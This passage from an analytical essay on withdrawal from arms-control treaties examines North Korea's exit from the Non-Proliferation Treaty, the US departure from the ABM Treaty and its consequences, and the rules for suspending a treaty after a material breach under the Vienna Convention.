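Real governments do not know the payoffs. The value of a weapon depends on whether rivals build it too, and the penalty for leaving depends on a coalition that may never form. Payoffs also change, as in Huysmans and Crombez's model of currency unions and federations, where each member's benefits rise and fall at random and a member may stay through a bad period in the hope of improvement. They find that exit penalties can ensure that a union breaks up only when this is better for the members as a whole, provided the penalties vary with circumstances. For a weapons treaty, that might mean a low penalty in a real emergency and a high one for a violator, which again requires someone to tell the two apart.

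The model also treats a state as a single decision-maker, but one government may want to leave and the next may want to return. The Paris Agreement on climate change barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced the first US withdrawal in June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Joe Biden won. As Huikuri and Shim note, the United States was out for 107 days. With a three-month notice period, the government that gave notice would usually still be in office when the withdrawal took effect.

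A high R may also keep states from joining. A state that valued the weapon at 10 and membership at 3 would have had no reason to sign. The numbers make more sense for a member that found the weapon valuable only later, perhaps because of a new threat. Suppose a government deciding whether to join thinks there is a 40 percent chance of such a threat, and expects the weapon to be worth 10 if the threat appears and nothing otherwise.

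Staying out of the treaty is then worth 4 on average. With good inspections (q = 0.6) and R = 2, joining is worth 5, because the government can benefit from membership while there is no threat and leave if the threat appears. With R = 8, it would do better to stay and comply even under threat, so joining is worth only 3. The government would therefore not join, although the same penalty kept an existing member from leaving.

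Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that a state that expects to grow stronger gives something up by accepting a high exit cost, so other states may have to offer it concessions to reach agreement. Meyer also uses this analysis to explain why treaties with many members tend to have lower exit costs than treaties between two states.

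## North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1993 to 2006

North Korea broke its safeguards obligations in secret and gave notice of withdrawal once inspectors became suspicious. In the model above, this combination of cheating and leaving is the hardest to deter. North Korea was the first country to withdraw from the NPT. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended it the day before it was due to take effect, and completed it in 2003 on one day's notice.

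### From accession to the first notice

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985 to get power reactors from the Soviet Union, which reportedly made membership a condition of the sale. The reactors never arrived. New members have 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea's took effect on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997). North Korea's state news agency, KCNA (2003), later blamed the delay on US nuclear weapons in South Korea. North Korea signed the agreement in January 1992, the same month the United States and South Korea called off Team Spirit, their annual military exercise.

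In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear facilities. It had built a small reactor at Yongbyon and was building two larger ones, one nearby and one elsewhere. It also had what it called a "radiochemical laboratory", which was actually a reprocessing plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. Fischer estimates that one of the unfinished reactors could have produced enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year. North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and told them it had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990.

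The inspectors' samples contradicted this. Reprocessing produces plutonium and liquid waste, and their compositions should correspond if they come from a single batch of fuel. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explains that the plutonium did not match the waste, and that neither fitted the declared history of the fuel. The agency concluded that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times and probably had more plutonium than it admitted, though the extra could have been grams or kilograms.

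More waste samples could have helped settle the question. US satellite images showed two undeclared structures of the kind used to store nuclear waste. North Korea had tried to disguise them by planting trees. Inspectors briefly visited one in September 1992 and saw only a one-storey building, but later learned that it had another level underground. North Korea refused further access, arguing that the sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on another country's intelligence. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993, and the agency's board backed the request on 25 February.

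On 12 March North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the NPT. Its main reasons were the resumption of Team Spirit and the demand to inspect its military sites. Blix replied the same day that safeguards would remain in force throughout the three-month notice period and that the request for access still stood. North Korea refused to admit the inspectors.

On 1 April 1993 the IAEA board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. According to *NPT Withdrawal* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 2005), most Council members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and not make nuclear weapons, but China objected. The Council's resolution of 11 May only called on North Korea to comply with its safeguards agreement. It passed by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

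Direct talks with the United States achieved more. In a joint statement on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea agreed to suspend it for as long as it considered necessary, and the United States promised not to use or threaten force against North Korea.

### What the Agreed Framework bought

North Korea now claimed a "unique status" under the NPT. It let inspectors maintain their cameras and seals but refused full inspections. In December 1993 Blix reported that these limited checks no longer gave any meaningful assurance that the declared facilities were peaceful. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its small reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct how the reactor had been used, and therefore how much plutonium North Korea might have made.

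The IAEA's board suspended most technical assistance to North Korea on 10 June 1994. North Korea resigned from the agency three days later, although this did not end its duties under the NPT. The United States proposed sanctions in the Security Council and considered military action, and North Korea warned that sanctions would mean war. A meeting in Pyongyang between former US President Jimmy Carter and North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, then reopened negotiations. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October.

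Under the deal, North Korea would freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant, let the IAEA monitor the freeze, eventually dismantle the facilities and remain a party to the NPT. In return, a US-led consortium would supply two large light-water reactors, costing about $4 billion, by a target date of 2003. The reactors would run on imported fuel, making North Korea dependent on foreign suppliers. The United States would also arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil until the first reactor was ready. North Korea did not have to comply fully with safeguards until much of the reactor project was complete, so the IAEA expected to wait at least five years to inspect the two suspected waste sites.

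US critics objected that North Korea was getting reactors and oil for stopping something it should never have done. They had a point, since North Korea's notice of withdrawal had turned a demand for inspection into a negotiation over what the United States would give in return. But the deal stopped the country's plutonium production for about eight years, under IAEA monitoring. Fischer notes that the critics had no credible alternative.

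The project then fell behind schedule. North Korea complained that the contract for the reactors came nearly eight months late, in December 1995, and that work on the site did not begin until August 1997. Workers poured the first reactor's concrete only in August 2002. In 2000, the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to check North Korea's original declaration. Key nuclear components were due in mid-2005, so the work had to begin by mid-2002 at the latest. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, North Korea would not even discuss a plan for the work. North Korea maintained that full inspections were not due until it had received the turbines and generators.

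### The uranium dispute and the second announcement

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. The programme would have given North Korea a second route to a bomb, outside the facilities frozen under the deal. North Korea seemed to confirm the programme, then denied it. In November the consortium decided to stop the oil deliveries, and on 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it was ending the freeze.

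The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) reports that between 21 and 24 December North Korea cut the agency's seals and disabled its cameras, including those at a pond holding more than 8,000 used fuel rods. On 27 December North Korea told the inspectors to leave. The last two were due to depart on 31 December.

On 6 January 2003 the IAEA's board called on North Korea to cooperate or face a further finding of non-compliance. Four days later, the *Official Statement of the Government of The DPR of Korea* (2003) declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of the withdrawal North Korea had suspended in 1993. It also declared the country free of its safeguards agreement but denied any intention to produce nuclear weapons. North Korea's UN ambassador gave 11 January as the effective date.

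### Whether one day of notice was enough

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993 and suspended it on 11 June, with one day of the three-month notice period left. When it lifted the suspension in 2003, it claimed that only one day of notice remained.

In an early account of the suspension, WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, wrote that North Korea thought it had already left the NPT and had put the effects on hold for the talks, while Western governments thought it was still a member. The joint statement with the United States partly supports North Korea's view, because it let North Korea decide how long the suspension would last. KCNA also quoted a US official and Blix as recognizing North Korea's unique status. But these remarks were mainly about which inspections North Korea would accept, and Blix had reported that limited inspections were inadequate.

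The argument that North Korea had to give a new three months' notice is stronger. Article X.1 of the NPT does not mention suspending a notice, and Article 68 of the Vienna Convention provides only for revoking one. North Korea also promised in the Agreed Framework to remain a party to the treaty, which fits poorly with its claim that it had been one day from leaving. In November 2002 the IAEA's board still described it as a party.

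The reasons North Korea gave in 2003 also weaken its argument. They included President George W. Bush's "axis of evil" speech, reports that the United States had made North Korea a possible nuclear target, and the end of the oil deliveries. None of these events had happened in 1993, so other governments had never had three months to respond to them. If one day's notice was enough, any member could give notice, suspend it on the last day and keep the option of leaving a day later indefinitely. Bunn and Rhinelander write that North Korea apparently saw no need to give reasons in 2003, but its statement gave several.

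If North Korea had to give a new three months' notice, its withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003. Du Preez and Potter (2003) called this the generally held view in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, published two days before that date. Kirgis (2003) was less certain in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* and, like Joyner and Asada, thought the withdrawal might be valid even without proper notice.

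### What happened to the safeguards agreement

North Korea's safeguards agreement was to remain in force "as long as" the country was a party to the NPT, so a valid withdrawal would also end the inspectors' right of entry. North Korea claimed that the agreement had been virtually suspended since June 1993 and had lapsed completely in January 2003. The IAEA's board confirmed on 12 February 2003 that the agreement "remains binding and in force", which was correct if the withdrawal would not take effect until April.

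After April the agency could not determine whether its agreement with North Korea still applied, because it is not a party to the NPT and does not consider itself entitled to decide which states are.

North Korea also had an older safeguards agreement, signed in 1977. Ford points out in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that agreements of this type do not depend on NPT membership. But this one covered only two research facilities, not the reactor and reprocessing plant that could supply plutonium for weapons.

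North Korea expelled the inspectors while everyone, including North Korea, still considered it a member of the treaty. Its later withdrawal gave it a legal argument for keeping them out.

### The Security Council's meeting of 9 April 2003

The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council on 12 February 2003. Aita (2003), reporting for a US government news service, gives the vote as 31 to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. The Council discussed the referral in a closed meeting on 9 April, the day before the withdrawal is usually considered to have taken effect. Afterwards its president told reporters that members had "expressed their concern" and would follow developments. The Council adopted no resolution and did not rule on the one-day argument.

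Du Preez and Potter give several reasons for the weak response. China and Russia opposed the Council's involvement, and China argued that even a critical statement would complicate diplomacy. The Iraq war had divided the Council. Pakistan, then a member, had never joined the NPT and had reportedly cooperated with North Korea on missiles and enrichment. The United States helped put the issue on the agenda but did not press for action. North Korea had also warned again that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. Its UN ambassador repeated the threat at a news conference on the day of the announcement, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2003).

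Bunn and Rhinelander mostly blame China, which they say kept the Security Council from even requiring North Korea to observe the treaty while members considered its reasons for leaving. China preferred negotiations. It first hosted talks with North Korea and the United States, and in August 2003 it began hosting the six-party talks, which also included Japan, Russia and South Korea.

The Council had time to respond despite North Korea's one-day notice. It could have met on 11 January, and it had the board's referral for eight weeks before it discussed the case. A year's notice would probably have made little difference, since the Council did not impose sanctions until more than three and a half years after the announcement.

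### The 2006 test and Resolution 1718

North Korea declared in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons. That September it agreed in the six-party talks to abandon them and return to the NPT, but the parties soon disagreed about when to discuss supplying it with a light-water reactor. The United States also acted against a bank in Macau that held North Korean funds, and North Korea refused to give up its weapons while the funds remained frozen.

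On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear device. The explosion was small, probably less than one kiloton according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010), but it removed any doubt that the country had a weapons programme. Five days later the Security Council adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to impose binding measures in response to threats to peace. The resolution imposed sanctions, including embargoes on some goods, and demanded that North Korea return to the NPT and accept safeguards. Tougher sanctions followed in later years.

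The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006 because it had tested a nuclear device. The Council had received North Korea's notice of withdrawal in January 2003 and the IAEA's finding of non-compliance a month later, but had not imposed sanctions in response to either.

### The nameplate and the unresolved legal status

Nobody with a formal role in the NPT ruled on whether North Korea had left. The three depositaries (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) could not agree on how to treat it, as Kucia reported in *NPT Meeting Confronts New Nuclear Threats*. UN documents still listed North Korea as a party in 2010, with a note that its status was "uncertain".

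The question of whether North Korea was still a member became urgent in late April 2003, when the NPT's members met in Geneva to prepare for their 2005 review conference. Either displaying or removing the country's nameplate would have implied an answer. The chairman, László Molnár of Hungary, took custody of the nameplate and kept it in the room, out of sight. He told Kucia that the dispute could otherwise have driven the meeting "into a procedural quagmire". The chair of the 2005 conference also set the nameplate aside. Ford, a former US official responsible for non-proliferation, calls the practice a "diplomatic charade".

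The International Peace Institute gives several reasons why NPT members avoided deciding whether to accept North Korea's withdrawal. Without a decision, other states would have no official withdrawal to cite as a precedent if North Korea came back. Accepting the withdrawal and doing nothing would have suggested that a state could prepare a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave. Punishing North Korea would have required a legal basis for penalizing a country that had used a treaty right. Accepting the withdrawal would also have recognized a new kind of nuclear-armed state, one that had promised not to build the bomb and then left the NPT to do so.

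The ambiguity also had drawbacks. North Korea could offer to return to the NPT in negotiations, as it did in September 2005, although legally it might never have left. Because nobody formally rejected the one-day argument, another state could try it. Members also missed an early chance to agree on how they would respond to a withdrawal. NTI's *Second NPT PrepCom*, an account of the 2003 meeting, credits Molnár with a smooth start but calls the members' acceptance of the arrangement a "soft" reaction to one of the treaty's most serious challenges.

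Leaving the question open made sense in the spring of 2003, because North Korea had already suspended one withdrawal and might have suspended another. It is harder to defend over the long term, because the main benefit depended on North Korea returning, which it has not done.

### Whether the clause or the Council was to blame

One of the two main explanations for how North Korea got away with violating the treaty is that the withdrawal clause let it escape its obligations. Ford emphasizes that North Korea announced its withdrawal after inspectors caught it violating the treaty in 1993, and completed the withdrawal after US officials confronted it about uranium in 2002. In March 1993, Time's *Inspection Lockout* reported that the withdrawal had removed the legal basis for the special inspection. Safeguards still applied during the notice period, so this was premature, but it would have been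 true three months later. Joyner observes that a state that withdraws has the same legal status as countries such as India, which never joined the treaty.

The other explanation is that the Security Council could have acted whatever the clause allowed. Kirgis wrote in January 2003 that the Council could treat the withdrawal, together with the expulsion of inspectors and North Korea's plans to restart its facilities, as a threat to peace. Bunn and Rhinelander argue that the Council could even forbid a withdrawal. Their claim is more controversial, but the Council did not need that power to impose sanctions or demand inspections. In January 1992 its members had declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatened international peace, and had promised "appropriate measures" when the IAEA reported violations.

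The Council's record supports the second explanation.

| Date | North Korea's position under the NPT | The Council's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 1993 | Member, serving its notice period | Called on it to comply with safeguards |
| March 1994 | Withdrawal suspended | Called on it to let inspectors finish their work |
| April 2003 | Last day of notice, on the usual view | Expressed concern |
| October 2006 | Outside the treaty, on the usual view | Imposed binding sanctions |

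The Security Council acted most forcefully after North Korea had left the treaty. If the withdrawal clause had held the Council back, it should have acted more forcefully while North Korea was still a member. By the time it acted, a nuclear test had changed the politics, and China, which had resisted action in 1993 and 2003, did not veto the resolution. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that the NPT and the IAEA succeeded in exposing the violations, and that enforcement was never their role.

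The withdrawal clause still helped North Korea, mainly in 1993. The three-month deadline put pressure on the United States to negotiate, and the eventual deal postponed the special inspection for years. In 2003 the clause gave governments that wanted to avoid a confrontation a respectable reason not to act, because North Korea was claiming a right the treaty granted. It is uncertain whether earlier sanctions would have worked, because North Korea mined its own uranium and had built its own reactor, so it depended little on foreign nuclear supplies. It also conducted another nuclear test in 2009 despite the sanctions of 2006.

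If the NPT had barred states in violation from leaving, North Korea would have remained a member on paper, but the Security Council would still have had to make it admit inspectors. While North Korea was a member on paper from 1993 to 2002, the IAEA never got the access it had requested to the two suspected waste sites.

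## The United States' withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 without accusing Russia of violating it. It gave the required six months' notice and stated its reasons. Russia called the decision a mistake but did not dispute its legality. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT seven months later, after inspectors had found evidence of a violation. The argument about the American withdrawal has since been over whether the reasons were good enough and whether it caused a new arms race.

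### What the treaty limited and why

The treaty restricted defences against strategic ballistic missiles, the long-range rockets that carry nuclear warheads between continents. It first allowed each country two defensive sites, but a 1974 amendment reduced this to one, either around the capital or around a field of missile silos. The Soviet Union chose Moscow and the United States chose North Dakota. The American site operated only from October 1975 to February 1976, when Congress stopped funding it.

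The ABM Treaty barred both countries from defending their territory as a whole. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002) lists several other bans. The two countries could not develop or test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. They also could not give the restricted systems to other countries or upgrade other weapons, such as anti-aircraft missiles, to stop strategic missiles.

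Each government feared the other's defences because it relied on its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A defence too weak to stop a full-scale attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. A country facing such a defence would want more missiles to be sure that some got through. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, was certain that the Soviet Union would react this way to a large US system. Henry Kissinger told the Senate in 1972 that limiting defences would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons.

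Dodge (2020), in *Missile Defense Reckoning is Coming*, argues that events proved this theory wrong. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 15,000 nuclear weapons in 1972 to more than 40,000 in the mid-1980s, while the US stockpile shrank. These figures refute the hope that limiting defences would by itself end the Soviet build-up, but they don't show how many weapons the Soviet Union would have built if it had faced a large American defence.

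### The exit terms and the 1972 warning

Article XV allowed either party to withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that its supreme interests were in jeopardy. On 9 May 1972, seventeen days before the signing, the chief US negotiator, Gerard Smith, told the Soviet delegation that if the two countries did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years, US supreme interests "could be jeopardized", and this "would constitute a basis for withdrawal". The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* reproduces the warning.

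The statement was unilateral, so it did not change the treaty. In it, the United States tied the limits on defences to later limits on offensive weapons, using its right to withdraw as pressure to negotiate them. The five years ended in 1977 without an agreement. The two countries signed one in 1979, and although the US Senate never approved it, the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty for more than two decades.

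Russia later issued a similar warning. START II, which Russia and the United States had signed in 1993, would have limited each country to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads. The Russian parliament's ratification law of April 2000, reprinted in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000), named a US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as an extraordinary event that would entitle Russia to leave START II. Russia was trying to deter the withdrawal by attaching a consequence to it in advance.

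### From failed talks to the notice

By then the United States wanted a defence against a small number of missiles from countries such as North Korea. President Bill Clinton's administration tried to negotiate changes to the treaty to allow this. In April 2000 the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, called for keeping the treaty but said Russia was "ready to listen to any suggestions", according to the Arms Control Association. The talks produced no amendment.

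President George W. Bush, who took office in 2001, wanted to replace the treaty altogether. Bush and Vladimir Putin discussed it at several meetings that year, and in July they agreed to hold linked talks on offensive and defensive weapons. The United States pressed Russia to join it in leaving the treaty. Russia refused, and in November the two presidents acknowledged that they still disagreed.

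On 13 December 2001, three months after the attacks of 11 September, the United States sent formal notice of withdrawal to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, citing the missile and terrorist threats described earlier. It noted that the Soviet Union no longer existed but did not argue that this had ended the treaty. It described its relationship with Russia as "cooperative rather than adversarial".

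The United States did not accuse Russia of cheating in its withdrawal notice. The Soviet Union had violated the treaty in the 1980s by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, but that was not among the reasons for leaving. Enforcement had not failed, because Russia was keeping to the limits and there was no current violation to punish. A stronger inspectorate, a court with jurisdiction or a Security Council without vetoes would have made no difference, since the United States no longer wanted to keep to the limits itself. Withdrawal took the place of an amendment that Russia would not accept. In terms of the earlier model, the banned capability had become more valuable to the United States, and the penalty for leaving looked small.

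### The lawsuit in Congress

Some members of Congress objected that the president could not end a treaty alone. The US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to make a treaty but has no provision for leaving one. On 11 June 2002, two days before the withdrawal took effect, a group of House members led by Dennis Kucinich sued Bush and two cabinet members. According to the Arms Control Association, they argued that Bush needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

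Judge John Bates dismissed the case on 30 December without deciding whether the members of Congress who sued were right. According to the Congressional Research Service, he held that the alleged injury was to Congress as an institution, so the 32 members then in the case could not sue over it as individuals. He also held that the case raised a political question, and that Congress itself had never claimed that the president had taken away its rights. Bates followed the reasoning of four Supreme Court justices in *Goldwater v. Carter*, a 1979 case about President Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan. The Arms Control Association reported that the members decided in January 2003 not to appeal.

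No court has settled whether the Constitution lets a president withdraw from a treaty alone. In practice, though, a US president needs 67 senators to join a treaty but can leave it without anyone else's agreement, unless Congress as a body is willing to contest the withdrawal. Other governments have to allow for this when they judge how long an American commitment will last.

### Russia's mild first response

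Putin responded in a short statement on the day of the notice. He accepted that the treaty allowed withdrawal in exceptional circumstances but called the decision "mistaken". He said that it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long been able to overcome missile defences. He also asked for a binding agreement to cut each side's strategic warheads to between 1,500 and 2,200.

On 24 May 2002, before the US withdrawal took effect, Bush and Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty. It required each country to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads by 31 December 2012. The limit applied only on that day, which was also when the treaty was due to end. The treaty had no inspections of its own and relied on those of START I, which was due to expire in 2009.

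The Moscow Treaty also dropped the supreme-interests test. Either country could leave on three months' notice without claiming that anything extraordinary had happened. The US government told the Senate that this gave each side more flexibility to respond to unforeseen circumstances.

The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, called the move "more symbolic than substantive", because START II had never entered into force and the Moscow Treaty had effectively replaced it. Sergei Ivanov, the Russian defence minister, denied that Russia was retaliating. Bellona (2002), an environmental group, quoted him as saying that the American defence system existed only in "virtual space". Officials at the Russian foreign ministry were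 angrier, and some blamed the United States for the end of START II.

START II would have banned multiple warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles. President George H. W. Bush had called such warheads "the most destabilizing strategic weapons", because one missile can threaten several targets and is itself a tempting target. The one practical effect of the treaty's end was that Russia could keep its old multiple-warhead missiles longer instead of paying for many new single-warhead ones. Boese reports that Russia had long considered START II unfair for this reason, and that George W. Bush's administration was not much concerned about losing the ban.

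Russia's attempt to make withdrawal more damaging for the United States had therefore failed. Many Russian politicians disliked START II but had come to see it as leverage to save the ABM Treaty. This could work only if the United States cared more about START II than about missile defence. By June 2002 the United States had a substitute for START II, so losing the treaty did it little harm.

### Whether the withdrawal led to Russia's new weapons

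On 1 March 2018 Putin presented a set of new strategic weapons and called them a response to the American withdrawal and the missile defences that followed. They included the Sarmat, a heavy missile; the Avangard, a manoeuvrable hypersonic glider; a nuclear-powered cruise missile later named Burevestnik; and the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. In RFE/RL's transcript, *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*, he says that Russia had tried for 15 years to bring the United States back to serious talks.

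Some Western analysts broadly accept this account. The Carnegie Endowment's *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty...* (2021) argues that history "appears to back him up", on the grounds that Russia first tested the glider in about 2004, two years after the withdrawal took effect. That date is wrong, because Soviet engineers began work on the glider in the 1980s, and test launches took place in 1990, 1991 and 1992. After a long break, Russia held another on 27 June 2001, almost six months before Bush gave notice.

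Accounts differ on when Russia revived the glider project. Chatham House, a British think tank, says it did so after the US withdrawal, while CSIS, an American one, dates the revival to the mid-1990s, citing reports about the manufacturer. The June 2001 launch fits the earlier date better. The withdrawal may still have helped the project survive. The glider seems to have won official backing after a demonstration in February 2004, when Russian leaders could cite the end of the ABM Treaty as a justification, but Russia nearly cancelled it a decade later after more failed tests.

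The Soviet defence industry had used the same justification before. In 1985 it put together a package of programmes to counter President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a large missile defence. Most of the weapons in the package, including the glider, were older than the initiative.

The case is stronger for the Burevestnik, which outside experts had not known about before the 2018 speech. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reports that development began after the United States left the treaty, but this account repeats the government's own justification. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says Putin warned in 2001 that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons that did not follow ballistic paths, but his statement of 13 December 2001 contained no such warning. In October 2025 Russia announced successful tests of the Burevestnik and the Poseidon.

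The Sarmat replaces an ageing Soviet missile, so Russia would have needed something like it anyway. But it carries several warheads, which START II would have banned. That ban is probably the most direct legal link between the withdrawal and the new weapons, although this assumes that START II would otherwise have entered into force. Russia had waited seven years to ratify it, and the United States had not approved the related agreements that Russia demanded.

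Russia may not have needed any of these weapons. By 2020 the United States had deployed 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, fewer than Russia had around Moscow. In the 2018 speech Putin said that all of Russia's intercontinental missiles already carried cheap and effective means of getting past missile defences. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concluded that the new weapons were expensive solutions to a problem that largely did not exist.

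Russia probably feared what the United States might build later, such as space-based interceptors. The ABM Treaty would have banned these, and the United States is now pursuing them as part of a programme called Golden Dome. In September 2025 Putin warned that such interceptors could undo Russia's efforts to keep the balance in strategic weapons, according to CSIS's *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*. The withdrawal removed the legal limit on these defences long before the United States tried to build them.

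The evidence partly supports Putin's claim. The withdrawal gave Russia's weapons designers a strong argument for funding and made future American defences harder to predict. It did not start the glider programme, and nobody outside the Russian government can say whether the other programmes would have gone ahead without it.

### Whether the withdrawal set a bad precedent

Defenders of the withdrawal think the clause worked properly. The treaty was almost 30 years old, the Soviet Union, one of its two original parties, no longer existed, and countries that the negotiators had hardly considered were building long-range missiles. The United States tried to negotiate, then left openly instead of cheating or interpreting the text too loosely. Dodge adds that critics had predicted an arms race and the end of arms control with Russia, but that the two countries signed the Moscow Treaty instead.

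The Moscow Treaty is weaker evidence than Dodge suggests, because Bush had announced the American cuts in November 2001, a month before giving notice of withdrawal, and later told the Senate that the United States would have been prepared to make them alone. The cuts show that relations with Russia survived the withdrawal, but they did not result from it.

Critics reply that the United States did not need to leave. Senator Jack Reed argued in June 2002 that the technologies that would have violated the treaty were still years away, and that terrorists were more likely to use planes or ships than long-range missiles. The Carnegie Endowment's 2021 commentary points out that the treaty allowed up to 100 interceptors in North Dakota, which would have protected the country about as well as the 44 in Alaska and California. But Article I banned any defence of the national territory, whatever the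 number of interceptors. The commentary's case about performance is stronger. By 2021 the American system had hit its target in 11 of 19 tests, none of which involved more than one incoming intercontinental missile.

Critics argue that the United States weakened the legal standard for "extraordinary events", because its notice described a gradual spread of weapons over three decades and did not identify a sudden danger. If a slow trend is enough, parties to almost any long-lived arms control treaty will eventually have grounds to withdraw. However, the negotiators of 1963 chose vague words partly to cover new nuclear powers outside the treaty, and the American reasons are close to that concern. The Moscow Treaty went further by removing the "extraordinary events" requirement, but New START restored it in 2010.

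Critics also worry that the withdrawal showed other governments that a powerful state could leave a treaty with few consequences. The immediate consequences were certainly minor. Russia's only penalty was to give up a treaty that had never taken effect, and it signed a new one with the United States during the notice period. But there is little evidence that this changed any other country's behaviour. North Korea completed its withdrawal from the NPT seven months later, but it had first given notice in 1993. The United States provided the clearest repeat of its own example when it left the INF Treaty in 2019, that time citing a violation.

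## Suspending a treaty for breach compared with leaving it

In the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of seriously violating the ABM Treaty but stayed in it. When it left the treaty in 2002, it did not accuse Russia of cheating. Under international law, a state facing a serious violation can also respond by suspending all or part of the treaty. In arms control, other parties have usually disputed the suspending state's right to do so.

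### What Article 60 allows

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention defines a material breach as either an unjustified repudiation of a treaty or the violation of a rule that the treaty needs to achieve its purpose. According to a July 1988 White House paper reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, the International Law Commission, which drafted the Convention, thought such a violation had to be serious but did not have to concern one of the treaty's fundamental provisions. Violating a supporting rule, such as one on inspections, could also qualify if the rule had helped persuade a party to join.

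If a treaty has only two parties, a material breach by one entitles the other to terminate the treaty or to suspend all or part of it. If it has more, the options depend on who responds:

- The other parties can suspend or terminate the treaty if they all agree, either for the violator alone or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
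- Any other party can suspend its own obligations if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party".

The drafters wrote the last of these rules with disarmament in mind. Suppose five neighbouring countries agree not to build a weapon and one of them builds it. A neighbour cannot protect itself by suspending the ban only towards the violator, because any weapon it builds in response will also break its promise to the other three. The rule lets the neighbour suspend the ban towards all the other parties. It still cannot terminate the treaty on its own, so if it wants to be permanently free of the ban and the others disagree, it has to use the withdrawal clause.

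Under Article 65, a state that wants to suspend a treaty must tell the other parties what it proposes and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it can go ahead. If another party objects, they must look for a peaceful solution, and after 12 months without one, any of them can ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation, which produces only recommendations. Helfer explains that the law limits responses to breach to prevent a cycle of breach and counter-breach. The limits also let a violator delay a lawful response just by objecting.

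The United States has signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it, so it relies on customary law when it suspends a treaty. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), the Geneva law professor Robert Kolb writes that customary law also requires a state to consult the other parties, but does not impose the stricter procedure of the Vienna Convention's Article 65.

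### How the two options compare

| | Suspension for material breach | Withdrawal under a supreme-interests clause |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Another party must actually have committed a material breach | The state must decide that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests |
| Speed | At least three months under Article 65 unless the case is urgent, and longer if a party objects | The notice period, usually three or six months |
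| Scope | All or part of the treaty | The whole treaty, unless its text allows otherwise |
| Reversibility | The state can resume performance while the treaty is in force | The state can revoke its notice, but once it is out it must rejoin or negotiate a new treaty |
| Inspections | They can continue if the suspension leaves them out and the other side cooperates | The treaty right to inspect ends when the withdrawal takes effect |

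Suspending a treaty for breach differs from withdrawing mainly in the proof required. A government that suspends must be right about what the other government did, or its own refusal to perform is a breach. Its evidence may come from satellites or spies that it does not want to reveal, and the accused government will probably deny the accusation. A government that withdraws must act in good faith, but its withdrawal can be valid even if its accusation is false.

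Suspension is often faster than the table suggests, because governments seldom wait for the Article 65 procedure to finish before acting. The dispute over whether they were entitled to act continues afterwards.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A large radar in the interior could help direct a nationwide missile defence. Because such radars take years to build, the rule was meant to give each side plenty of warning. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building one near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia.

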